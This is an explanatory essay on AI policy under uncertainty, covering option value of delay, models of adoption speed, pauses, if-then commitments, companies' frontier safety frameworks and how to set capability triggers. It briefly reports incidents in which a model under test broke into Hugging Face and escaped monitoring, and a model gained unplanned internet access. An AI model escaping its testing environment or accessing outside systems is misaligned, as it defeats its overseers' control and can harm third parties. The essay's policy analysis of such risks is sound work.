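Most of the published work on AI that Convergence Analysis surveyed builds scenarios but stops well short of a full adaptive plan. The economist Anton Korinek set out three futures, in which AGI arrives in about five years, in about 20, or not any time soon. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how well European competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their variables allowed 486 combinations, too many to work through, so they mostly considered one variable at a time. That method misses cases where two changes matter only in combination.

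Kyle Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce more than 15 million possible combinations to four scenarios. The scenarios are therefore only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. In 2023 the British Government Office for Science described five possible states of AI in 2030 to help officials test their policies, but did not set out a dated sequence of actions for them.

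Anthropic came closer to assumption-based planning in *Core Views on AI Safety*. It considered worlds in which making AI safe is easy, moderately hard or nearly impossible, and planned research that would be useful in each. It also named the failure of its safety methods as a warning sign that making AI safe may be nearly impossible. Several AI companies have since promised particular safeguards for when their models reach particular abilities. This resembles the part of Walker's method in which planners prepare a response to each threshold.

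## Deciding how much to pay to keep options open

The Environment Agency has to secure land on the Thames for barriers it may never build. A company that delays an AI model for more testing loses income, and its customers go without the product. In return, both the agency and the company can decide later, when they know more. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value a choice has because it keeps later choices open, and they can calculate it in simple cases.

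### Where option value comes from

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the basic argument in 1974, using the example of a natural area that its owner could either preserve or develop. The owner can wait a year and still build, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. If people will know more next year about what the wilderness is worth, an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, which averages over its possible values today, makes building look better than it is. The calculation leaves out the owner's chance to use next year's information, which exists only if the land is still untouched. Claude Henry showed in the same year that people who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible actions too often. Both results hold even for people who are not averse to risk.

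The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a system brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. If it is dangerous, it causes a single loss of 100 that nobody can undo. The chance of danger is 10 percent. Deploying it now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

Suppose the company instead waits one period, learns for certain whether the system is dangerous, and deploys it only if it is safe. It gives up the first period's benefits and avoids the loss, so waiting is worth

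0.9 × 10 = 9.

Waiting is worth 9 and deploying at once is worth 8, so waiting is better by 1. Without new information, deploying in the second period would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so a company that waited would never deploy, and waiting would be worth 0. Learning the truth raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9, and Arrow and Fisher called this difference "quasi-option value". A planner who leaves it out compares 8 with 0 and deploys at once.

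Let p be the chance of danger. Deploying now is worth 20 − 120p and waiting is worth 10 − 10p. The two are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9 percent. Under an ordinary calculation that ignored learning, deploying would seem worthwhile whenever p was below about 17 percent.

| Chance of danger | Deploy now | Wait, learn, then decide | Most worth paying to be able to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 9.5 | 0 |
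| 10% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 15% | 2 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 20% | −4 | 8 | 8 |
| 30% | −16 | 7 | 7 |

The last column compares waiting with the best alternative, which is never deploying (worth 0) once the chance of danger passes 17 percent. The ability to wait is worth most near that point, where deploying the system and abandoning it are worth about the same. At 5 percent, being able to wait is worth nothing because the company should deploy anyway.

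If one ministry put the danger at 5 percent and another put it at 15 percent, they would disagree about whether to deploy or wait. If the first is right, waiting comes out 4.5 worse than deploying. If the second is right, deploying comes out 6.5 worse than waiting. A government that could not tell which was right and wanted to minimize its largest possible regret would wait.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave a more general rule in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time for a project whose value V moves up and down at random. It should not invest as soon as V exceeds I, because investing ends its chance to see whether V will fall. It should wait until V reaches

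V* = I × β/(β − 1),

where β is a number above 1 that gets smaller as V becomes more volatile. Suppose the interest rate is 4 percent and a year's delay costs the firm income worth 4 percent of V. Then

β = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of V's yearly percentage changes. If σ is 20 percent, β is 2, and the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm should invest. If σ is 40 percent, the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost.

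Nobody can reliably estimate σ for the dangers of AI, and those dangers may not change in the small random steps that the rule assumes. The break-even calculation is easier to use because officials only have to judge whether the chance of danger is above or below about 9 percent.

### Delay that teaches too little

The worth of waiting depends heavily on how much the company learns. Suppose its tests would reveal a danger only half the time. The company would then deploy whenever the tests found nothing, and waiting would be worth

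0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 4.

This is half what deploying now is worth. If q is the chance that the tests reveal a danger that exists, delay beats deploying now when

p × q × 100 > (1 − p) × 10.

The left side is the expected loss that delay prevents, and the right side is the benefit it gives up. If the chance of danger is 10 percent, the tests must catch at least 90 percent of dangers. Few people would claim that today's tests of AI models catch that many.

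Researchers may also use the delay to make the system safer. If they could not tell whether it was dangerous but could attempt a repair, the repair would need about an 82 percent chance of success to justify the delay. The possibility of making systems safer is central to Dario Amodei's case for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully companies train, inspect and hold back their models, and so rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of dice with fixed odds.

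Often the company can learn more by using the system a little than by waiting. Suppose it gives the system to a tenth of its customers in the first period. The trial brings benefits worth 1 if the system is safe and a loss of 10 if it is dangerous, and it reveals any danger before the company goes further. It is worth

0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9,

almost as much as waiting with perfect tests. The calculation assumes that a tenth of the customers means a tenth of the harm. This is roughly true of bad financial advice. It is false of a model that could help a single customer build a biological weapon.

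*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares waiting, trials and full deployment for companies that buy AI. A trial beats waiting when what the company learns is worth more than the trial costs. Greater uncertainty about future models makes both waiting and trials more valuable but does not change the value of deploying now. Faster expected progress can also justify delaying full deployment, because a system built around today's model may gain little from next year's. Tewari, who works for an investment firm, leaves out harm to anyone other than the buyer, so the results apply to business timing and cannot be used to decide when a dangerous system should go on sale.

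Tewari also repeats a warning from management research that a sequence of decisions is not automatically an option. It is one only if the company is really free to stop, has limited possible losses, and faces a real decision later. A trial that nobody would dare to end fails this test, and so does a delay after which the company will release the product whatever its testers find.

### A rival who may not wait

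Now suppose a rival with an identical system may deploy it while the company waits. If the system is dangerous, everyone suffers the loss of 100, whoever caused it. If the system is safe, the rival takes the whole market and the company that waited earns nothing. With r as the chance that the rival deploys, waiting is worth

(1 − r) × 9 − r × 0.1 × 100 = 9 − 19r

to the company. This is less than 8 if r is above about 5 percent, so even a small chance of being beaten is enough to make the company hurry.

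The country benefits from a safe system whichever company sells it. If the rival deploys, the country gets 8, the same as if the first company had not waited. If the rival holds back, the country gets 9. Waiting is therefore worth 9 − r to the country, which is never less than 8. So the public has no reason to want the company to hurry, even though "they will do it anyway" is a good reason for the company to do so.

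The conclusion changes if the rival is more careless. Suppose its version has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and the first company could keep it off the market by deploying first. The rival's deployment would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4 to the country, and waiting would be worth less than deploying if r were above about 8 percent. This is a reasonable argument for racing, but only if there is evidence that the rival is more dangerous and that being first would stop it. If the rival would deploy regardless, hurrying only adds the risk from the first company's version.

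Companies also have reason to hurry because they seldom pay for all the harm they cause. Even with no rival, a company facing a 10 percent chance of danger will deploy at once unless it expects to bear at least 90 of the 100 in losses.

The same problem arises between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI competition between a leading country and one six months behind. In the model, the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This result is largely an assumption, since the model's settings were chosen to make the follower catch up in 12 months. Still, it gives the amount of time advocates of a pause have to work with, unless an international agreement also holds the follower back.

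### Economic models of how fast to go

The two-period example has one company and one decision. Economists have built larger models in which society learns as a technology gradually spreads.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy where each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and the harm is greater the more capable it has become. Some industries will then be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, may find it impossible to give up language models even after learning that the models harm pupils.

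Nobody in the model knows whether a disaster will come, but every quiet year is reassuring. In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20 percent, and if it is harmful, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent. An industry should switch when its gain this year exceeds the lasting loss it risks. At the start, the probability of being trapped by a disaster is

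0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005 a year,

which multiplies the chance that the technology is harmful, the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if so, and the chance that the industry cannot switch back.

The industries that could do least harm switch first, and adoption stays slow for a long time before it speeds up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because it makes a possible disaster worse, and because the eventual gains are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. In industries where the possible harm is small compared with what the technology produces, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

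Companies that bear only part of the harm a technology causes adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend a separate tax for each industry or, if governments cannot do that, a temporary ban on the technology in the industries that could do the most harm.

The direction of these results is more useful than the dates. People in the model learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that experiments would look better if early use taught people how to use it safely. The calculation also works only if the technology's yearly rate of improvement is below the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the model marks down future benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 percent, so their faster case is close to the limit. Someone who expects AI to make the economy grow by 10 percent a year would have to change the model before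 using it to find an adoption date.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by using it and by waiting. In each period, an AI company decides how far to scale up, and it cannot scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than the public because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the public the best worst-case result when the regulator does not know what the company will learn or exactly how willing it is to take risks.

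They propose a speed limit that caps how much the company may scale up in each period. The regulator raises the cap more quickly or more slowly as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company chooses its own pace without penalty. If it goes slower than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep its own options open. The regulator has no reason to push it to go faster, because a company so keen on risk will not be more cautious than the public would like. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result for learning by doing alone, with a fixed tax and a strict quota on experiments.

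If the number of technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only one of these worst-case rules that the regulator would never want to replace halfway through, so the company cannot gain by waiting for the regulator to change its mind. But the proof assumes that the regulator can measure how far the company has scaled up and can enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should set it.

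### How much a pause can buy

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development quantitatively. In the model, an AI laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. A regulator promises to cap the monthly chance that people permanently lose control of AI. It also promises to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot overtake. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

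Gan takes the starting figures from the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. At full speed, the laboratory needs 18 months to get from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. With all the laboratory's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months:

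5.8 halvings × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months.

The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted one-year delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months would be too short, and no policy could keep both promises.

One way to keep options open is to devote the first year entirely to safety and then follow the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the schedule needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years and get no service for the first 30 months.

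In Gan's model, a month's pause is worth

(protection gained in the month × danger still ahead) − danger of keeping the present model running.

Early in the 18 months, a pause is worthwhile because the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger is still ahead. A year's pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. With safety research at its usual level, a pause is no longer worthwhile after about month 16, because the current model has become dangerous and there is little left to protect.

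A later pause would be better if safety researchers learned more from stronger models and their earlier findings went out of date. Gan tests a case where safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies. The best time to pause moves to month nine, when the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. The regulator would take a large risk with its timing to lower the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points.

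If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the laboratory would run each dangerous model for longer. A complete one-year pause at the start would still lower the chance by about five points, because the laboratory would have more computing power when it resumed and would pass through the most dangerous stages faster. This benefit depends on Gan's assumption that a given advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. Many people instead fear that computing power left unused during a pause would lead to a sudden and uncontrolled leap afterwards.

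Gan says the figures illustrate the AI Futures Project's judgements and do not estimate the real risk. AI researchers in surveys put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. The finding most likely to hold with better data is that a government cannot promise both safety and speed until someone has measured what safety research achieves.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to act before such measurements exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped prepare, calls their position an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

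This is Collingridge's dilemma with the added warning that early rules can be irreversible too. In the two-period example, acting early loses only one period's benefits. But a real law creates offices, specialists and companies that sell compliance services, and these may keep it in force after everyone knows it is useless. An early rule is a much better choice if it has an expiry date, or if it mainly produces evidence, as a duty to report accidents does.

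In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo now think the proposed pause was premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. Some people who favour pausing at a more dangerous stage agree. The models of 2023 lacked most of the abilities that worried them, so researchers would have had little to study, and a pause would have removed hardly any risk. In the formula, p and q were both small.

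The absence of disaster since then is only weak evidence against the pause, given hindsight bias. The point about learning does not depend on the outcome, because anyone could have asked in 2023 which experiments the laboratories would do in those six months and how the results might change their plans. The letter's supporters can reply that a first pause would have made later ones easier by teaching governments how to check that laboratories had stopped, even if it taught nobody much about AI. That is a real benefit, but a failed attempt could just as easily have persuaded people that pauses do not work.

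The case for slowing down is stronger in 2026, when there is more to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had tried for years to combine careful development with commercial success, and says the speed of progress since the summer helped change his mind. Gan reports that Amodei thinks slower progress could provide an extra year or two, and that safety researchers can get much more done with today's models than with earlier ones. If so, a month of delay gives more protection now than it would have in 2023.

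Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for customers and investors makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may want everyone to slow down for reasons unrelated to safety. This is a good reason to let somebody else decide when a pause should begin and end, though it doesn't refute the argument for one.

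Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the best-known case against long delays. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now alive would otherwise die eventually, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of existing people count. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

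The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this position abhorrent in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss. Someone who includes the people who might live in future centuries will use a far larger loss than someone who counts only those alive today. In the two-period example, raising the irreversible loss from 100 to 1,000 lowers the break-even chance of danger from 9 percent to 1 percent. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he cautioned that it leaves out other important factors and does not settle which timing would be best overall.

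Bostrom and Gan also differ about when to pause. Researchers may learn more from a pause just before deployment, because they can study the finished system. But the laboratory must first build and run that system, and in Gan's model most of the danger comes in the last three months of development. A late pause is therefore attractive only if the laboratory can keep a very capable system under control while people test it.

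A pause is most likely to teach researchers something when they have a specific question, a model to study it on, and a result in mind that would make them extend the pause. OpenAI's pause of September 2026, which followed a model's unplanned access to the internet, had a specific question. A pause with only an end date gives the laboratory no reason to do anything differently when the date arrives.

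### Cheap options and doors that close

A planner can often keep choices open without stopping development. The most important step is to notice which decisions cannot be reversed.

| Decision | Keeps later choices open | Closes them |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Run it on the company's own computers and admit a few users first | Publish the weights |
| Using AI in a public service | Keep some staff who can do the work without it | Dismiss everyone who knows the old method |
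| Buying an AI system | Design it so that another model can replace the present one | Build everything around one supplier's model |
| Making a rule | Set a review date and let officials update the technical details | Write today's methods into permanent law |
| Preparing to test models | Train a small team before anyone needs it | Start hiring after an accident |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. A company that keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own computers can later add safeguards, withdraw the model, or publish the weights. Once it publishes them, it can no longer add safeguards or withdraw the model, because people will have downloaded copies and can remove any safeguards from them. If it later discovers new dangers in the model, it can't reverse its decision to publish.

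Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can examine a published model without asking permission, and its users do not depend on one company staying in business or keeping its prices down. A company that withholds weights can preserve some of the research benefit by giving selected researchers access under contract. Withholding also achieves much less when an equally capable model is already public, because everyone then has access to the dangerous capabilities.

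The costs of cheap options add up, so a planner should not buy every option that looks worthwhile by itself. In the two-period example with a 10 percent chance of danger, being able to wait and learn the truth is worth 1. Suppose three different tests would each reveal the truth and cost 0.6. Each would pass a cost-benefit check alone, but together they would cost 1.8, and the company would learn nothing new from the second and third.

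## Setting triggers: what to measure, at what level and how early

A company that has kept its options open still has to decide when to use them. If it waits until a danger is obvious, the safeguards may take months to build, and many customers will already depend on the model. Several AI companies have therefore promised in advance what they will do if their models reach certain abilities. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) explains how such promises work. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has ability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further development until it does.

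Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt it. He argues that people who disagree about the pace of AI can still agree on such a commitment. Those who think the ability will arrive soon will expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive will expect to pay for little more than tests.

### The parts of a commitment

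Karnofsky's main example is an AI model that could advise people on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and very few of those want to. A model that could look at photographs of someone's work and explain what had gone wrong, as an expert adviser would, could enable many more people to make one.

He calls the ability that makes safeguards necessary a "tripwire". In this example, a model reaches it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing such a weapon. The person he imagines has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer must then make sure that a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal the model's weights. A developer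 who cannot do both should not release the model or even store it.

A working version of this commitment has six parts.

| Part | What somebody has to settle | In the weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to measure | How well novices do, with the model's help, on a harmless task of similar difficulty |
| Threshold | The result at which action falls due | A score that suggests the tripwire is near |
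| Buffer | How far below the danger to act | The gap between that score and a 10 percent chance of success |
| Action | What the company will do | Block the advice and protect the weights |
| Lead time | How long the action takes to work | The months or years needed to build filters and security |
| Authority | Who can order the action | A named executive who can stop a release |

The most informative experiment would be to ask novices to make the weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and count how many succeed. That is too dangerous to run. Researchers can give novices similar work with a harmless germ, but this is slow and expensive, so most testers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology instead. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, so an easy test can show that a model is far from the tripwire. A good score doesn't show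 that the model has reached it, because answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer and acting when test results indicate that the ability is fairly near.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky argues that if-then commitments are for safeguards that are costly or need long preparation. If quick and cheap measures would remove a risk, companies should take them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse harmful requests reliably without also refusing many harmless ones, for example, so a company cannot be sure of having this safeguard by any given date. Karnofsky also leaves out dangers that people would bring under control after the first incidents. For example, banks would respond to AI-assisted fraud by improving their fraud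 detection, which would limit the damage.

### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links required safeguards to the abilities of the company's most advanced models. Each framework includes a threshold close to Karnofsky's tripwire.

| Framework | Threshold for weapons advice | What falls due |
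|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters, access controls, a continuing search for ways around them, and protection of the weights |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Meaningful" help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Strong security for the model, and safeguards against misuse before release |
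| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Significant help to a non-expert in developing known biological threats | Security and release measures that the company chooses case by case |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has three more thresholds. The first covers new weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred world-leading specialists. The second covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has enough access and independence to sabotage their work. The third covers automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation.

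GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic used to promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that reach the automated-research threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safeguards, and it has not yet matched them. In other situations, it may pause but has not promised to.

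OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level could make an existing danger much worse. Under the framework, OpenAI must secure such a model during development and, for weapons and cyberattacks, have working safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented danger, so the safeguards must already work during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

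In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework used a buffer more explicitly. As Karnofsky describes it, the company ran early-warning tests set below its thresholds. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause release or development, or add other precautions such as more precise tests. It did not fix in advance which safeguards went with each threshold. A revision in September 2025 added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

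The frameworks also specify who decides. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They also need approval from the board and a separate trust if their case for going ahead depends largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At both companies, the people who usually decide are also responsible for the company's revenue.

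### Choosing what to measure

Tests of a model's abilities are the most common kind of trigger because they measure the danger most directly. But they come late, since testers need a trained model. They also cover only the abilities that somebody has thought to look for.

Computing power gives earlier warning. A company knows how much it will use before training begins, and outsiders can check the figure against chips and electricity bills. European law uses a threshold of this kind to decide which models need extra scrutiny. But training methods improve, so the same amount of computing power produces a more dangerous model each year. Computing power is therefore more useful for deciding when to test a model than for judging how dangerous it is. In 2024 Anthropic decided to repeat its full tests whenever effective compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in training methods,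 had grown fourfold, or after six months if a model had improved without further large-scale training.

OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that one of the measures would be perplexity, which is another way of expressing training loss. OpenAI has not specified the level of the first threshold. Training loss doesn't measure what models gain after pretraining, so the other tests in the proposal matter more.

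An incident can be a trigger even if nobody forecast it. One of the two reasons OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives for slowing down that summer is that a model under test had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Incidents reveal dangers that the tests missed, but only after some damage has happened and somebody has noticed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it. If a company monitors only the models its tests mark as dangerous, a mistake in the tests also makes the incident trigger less reliable.

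How people use a model matters as well. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends partly on how much people rely on AI systems and what those systems can access. A company could cross it without training a new model, just by letting an existing one approve changes to the company's software. This trigger is relatively easy to check because the company has records of what each model can access.

A company can also stop by default and continue only if somebody shows that it is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. OpenAI would like this to develop into full safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though it admits that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard. Under such a rule, a company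 doesn't need a test to catch the danger before it stops, but the decision to continue depends on who judges the safety argument. A company that judges its own argument will be more easily convinced.

These triggers fail for different reasons, so combining them helps. A planner can use computing power to decide when to test, use the test results to choose safeguards, and stop the work after an incident, whatever the tests found.

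### Working out the level

A threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the action. The worst case begins just after a test in which a model scored slightly below the trigger. The company will not test again until the next date in its schedule, and after that it needs the whole lead time to get the safeguards working. During both periods the models keep improving. The test may also have understated the model's ability. For the safeguards to be ready just as the danger arrives,

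trigger level × measurement error × 2^((lead time + test interval) ÷ doubling time) = danger level,

and therefore

trigger level = danger level × 2^(−(lead time + test interval) ÷ doubling time) ÷ measurement error.

Suppose a ministry believes that serious harm becomes possible when models have a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. The figure is invented, and nobody has shown that harm begins at any particular horizon. The safeguards take six months to build, the ministry tests every two months, and a test may understate the horizon by half. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the trigger should be

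160 × 2^(−8/7) ÷ 2 ≈ 36 hours.

If it doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger should be

160 × 2^(−8/3.6) ÷ 2 ≈ 17 hours.

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. A ministry that trusts METR's older trend would conclude that it still has time, while one that trusts the newer trend would conclude that it should already have started work. The two ministries agree about the danger and the test results but disagree about which trend to trust, so more testing of today's models will not settle the matter.

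If the ministry sets the trigger at 36 hours and the faster trend is right, the danger could arrive about four months before the safeguards work. If it sets the trigger at 17 hours and the slower trend is right, the safeguards will be ready at least seven and a half months before anybody needs them. If it thinks the trends are equally likely, it should choose the lower trigger unless a month of unnecessary safeguards does more than about half as much harm as a month of danger. METR's latest figures make the faster trend the more likely one, which strengthens the case for the lower trigger.

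The ministry can also change the other numbers in the formula.

| Change to the example | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 hours | 17 hours |
| Safeguards take 12 months | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| Safeguards take 3 months | 49 hours | 31 hours |
| Tests every week | 43 hours | 24 hours |
| Tests accurate to within a quarter | 58 hours | 27 hours |

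If the safeguards took a year to put in place, public models would pass the trigger before they were ready on either trend. If they took three months, models would not reach it in that time on either trend, and the two ministries would have no reason to disagree for now. Preparing the safeguards in advance therefore makes them available sooner and makes the decision depend less on the forecast. Testing every week without better safeguards or better tests would not resolve the disagreement.

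Anthropic's original policy had a numerical buffer of this kind. Its tests were meant to detect a dangerous ability while models still needed six times as much effective compute to reach it. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. Still, a company that starts building safeguards at a given test score has chosen a buffer even if it doesn't state one. Stating it lets other people check the assumptions.

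The formula assumes steady growth. In the worst case it leaves no slack, so any jump above the trend makes the safeguards late. In the best case, where the test is accurate and takes place on the day the model reaches the trigger, the ministry could absorb an extra jump of about 2.4 times on the slower trend or 2.9 times on the faster one. A jump of 4.4 times on the slower trend (about 15 months of progress) or 9.3 times on the faster one (about 12 months) would take a model from just below the trigger to the danger level at once.

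AI Impacts, by comparison, counted only jumps of more than ten years' progress, and no practical buffer would be large enough for one of those. To leave room for even a fivefold jump, the ministry would have to divide the trigger by five, to about seven hours on the slower trend and three on the faster. Public models passed both levels some time ago. A planner who takes jumps seriously therefore needs at least some safeguards working before any trigger is reached.

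### False alarms and misses

Lowering a trigger catches more dangerous models but also stops more safe ones. Suppose a regulator will test 100 models, ten of them dangerous, and the scores of the safe and dangerous models overlap. The numbers below are invented. In the last two columns, each false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

| Trigger | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
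|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Middle | 2 | 15 | 35 | 115 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 53 | 253 |

The middle trigger is best if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the low one is best if a miss is 50 times as bad. People who agree about what a test shows may still want different triggers, because they disagree about how bad a delay or an accident would be.

The low trigger raises 55 alarms, 45 of them false, and the table doesn't show how people react to so many false alarms. People who work with such an alarm learn to ignore it, as American officers did before Pearl Harbor. A company may also look for reasons why the latest alarm doesn't count.

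Testing in two stages reduces the problem. A cheap test with a low threshold decides which models need a closer look, and a more demanding test decides which ones need safeguards. If the demanding test cleared 40 of the 45 safe models and none of the dangerous ones, the regulator would hold up only five safe models. Anthropic did something similar in 2024 when it turned its threshold for autonomous work into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches a checkpoint, the company tests it further and speeds up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but does not have to have them in place yet. The demanding test takes up part of the lead time, so the first threshold has to be low enough to allow for it.

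### When nobody can rule out a danger

A framework can require action either when testers show that a model is dangerous or when they fail to show that it isn't. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it is likely to be for some time when models are improving fast.

Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely, and his own example shows how expensive it is to come close. Suppose testers want to be 95 percent confident that a novice using the model has less than a 10 percent chance of success. If the chance were exactly 10 percent, the probability that 29 novices would all fail is

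0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

So the testers need 29 novices, and all of them have to fail. If each novice had the $50,000 and six months that Karnofsky imagines, the trial would cost about $1.5 million. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would more than triple in those six months. The trial could also fail to clear a fairly safe model. Even if each novice had only a 2 percent chance of success, there would be a 44 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

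OpenAI acted on uncertainty of this kind in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standard. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported 25 days later that the model had reached the threshold. A rule requiring proof would have left the weaker controls in place for most of those 25 days.

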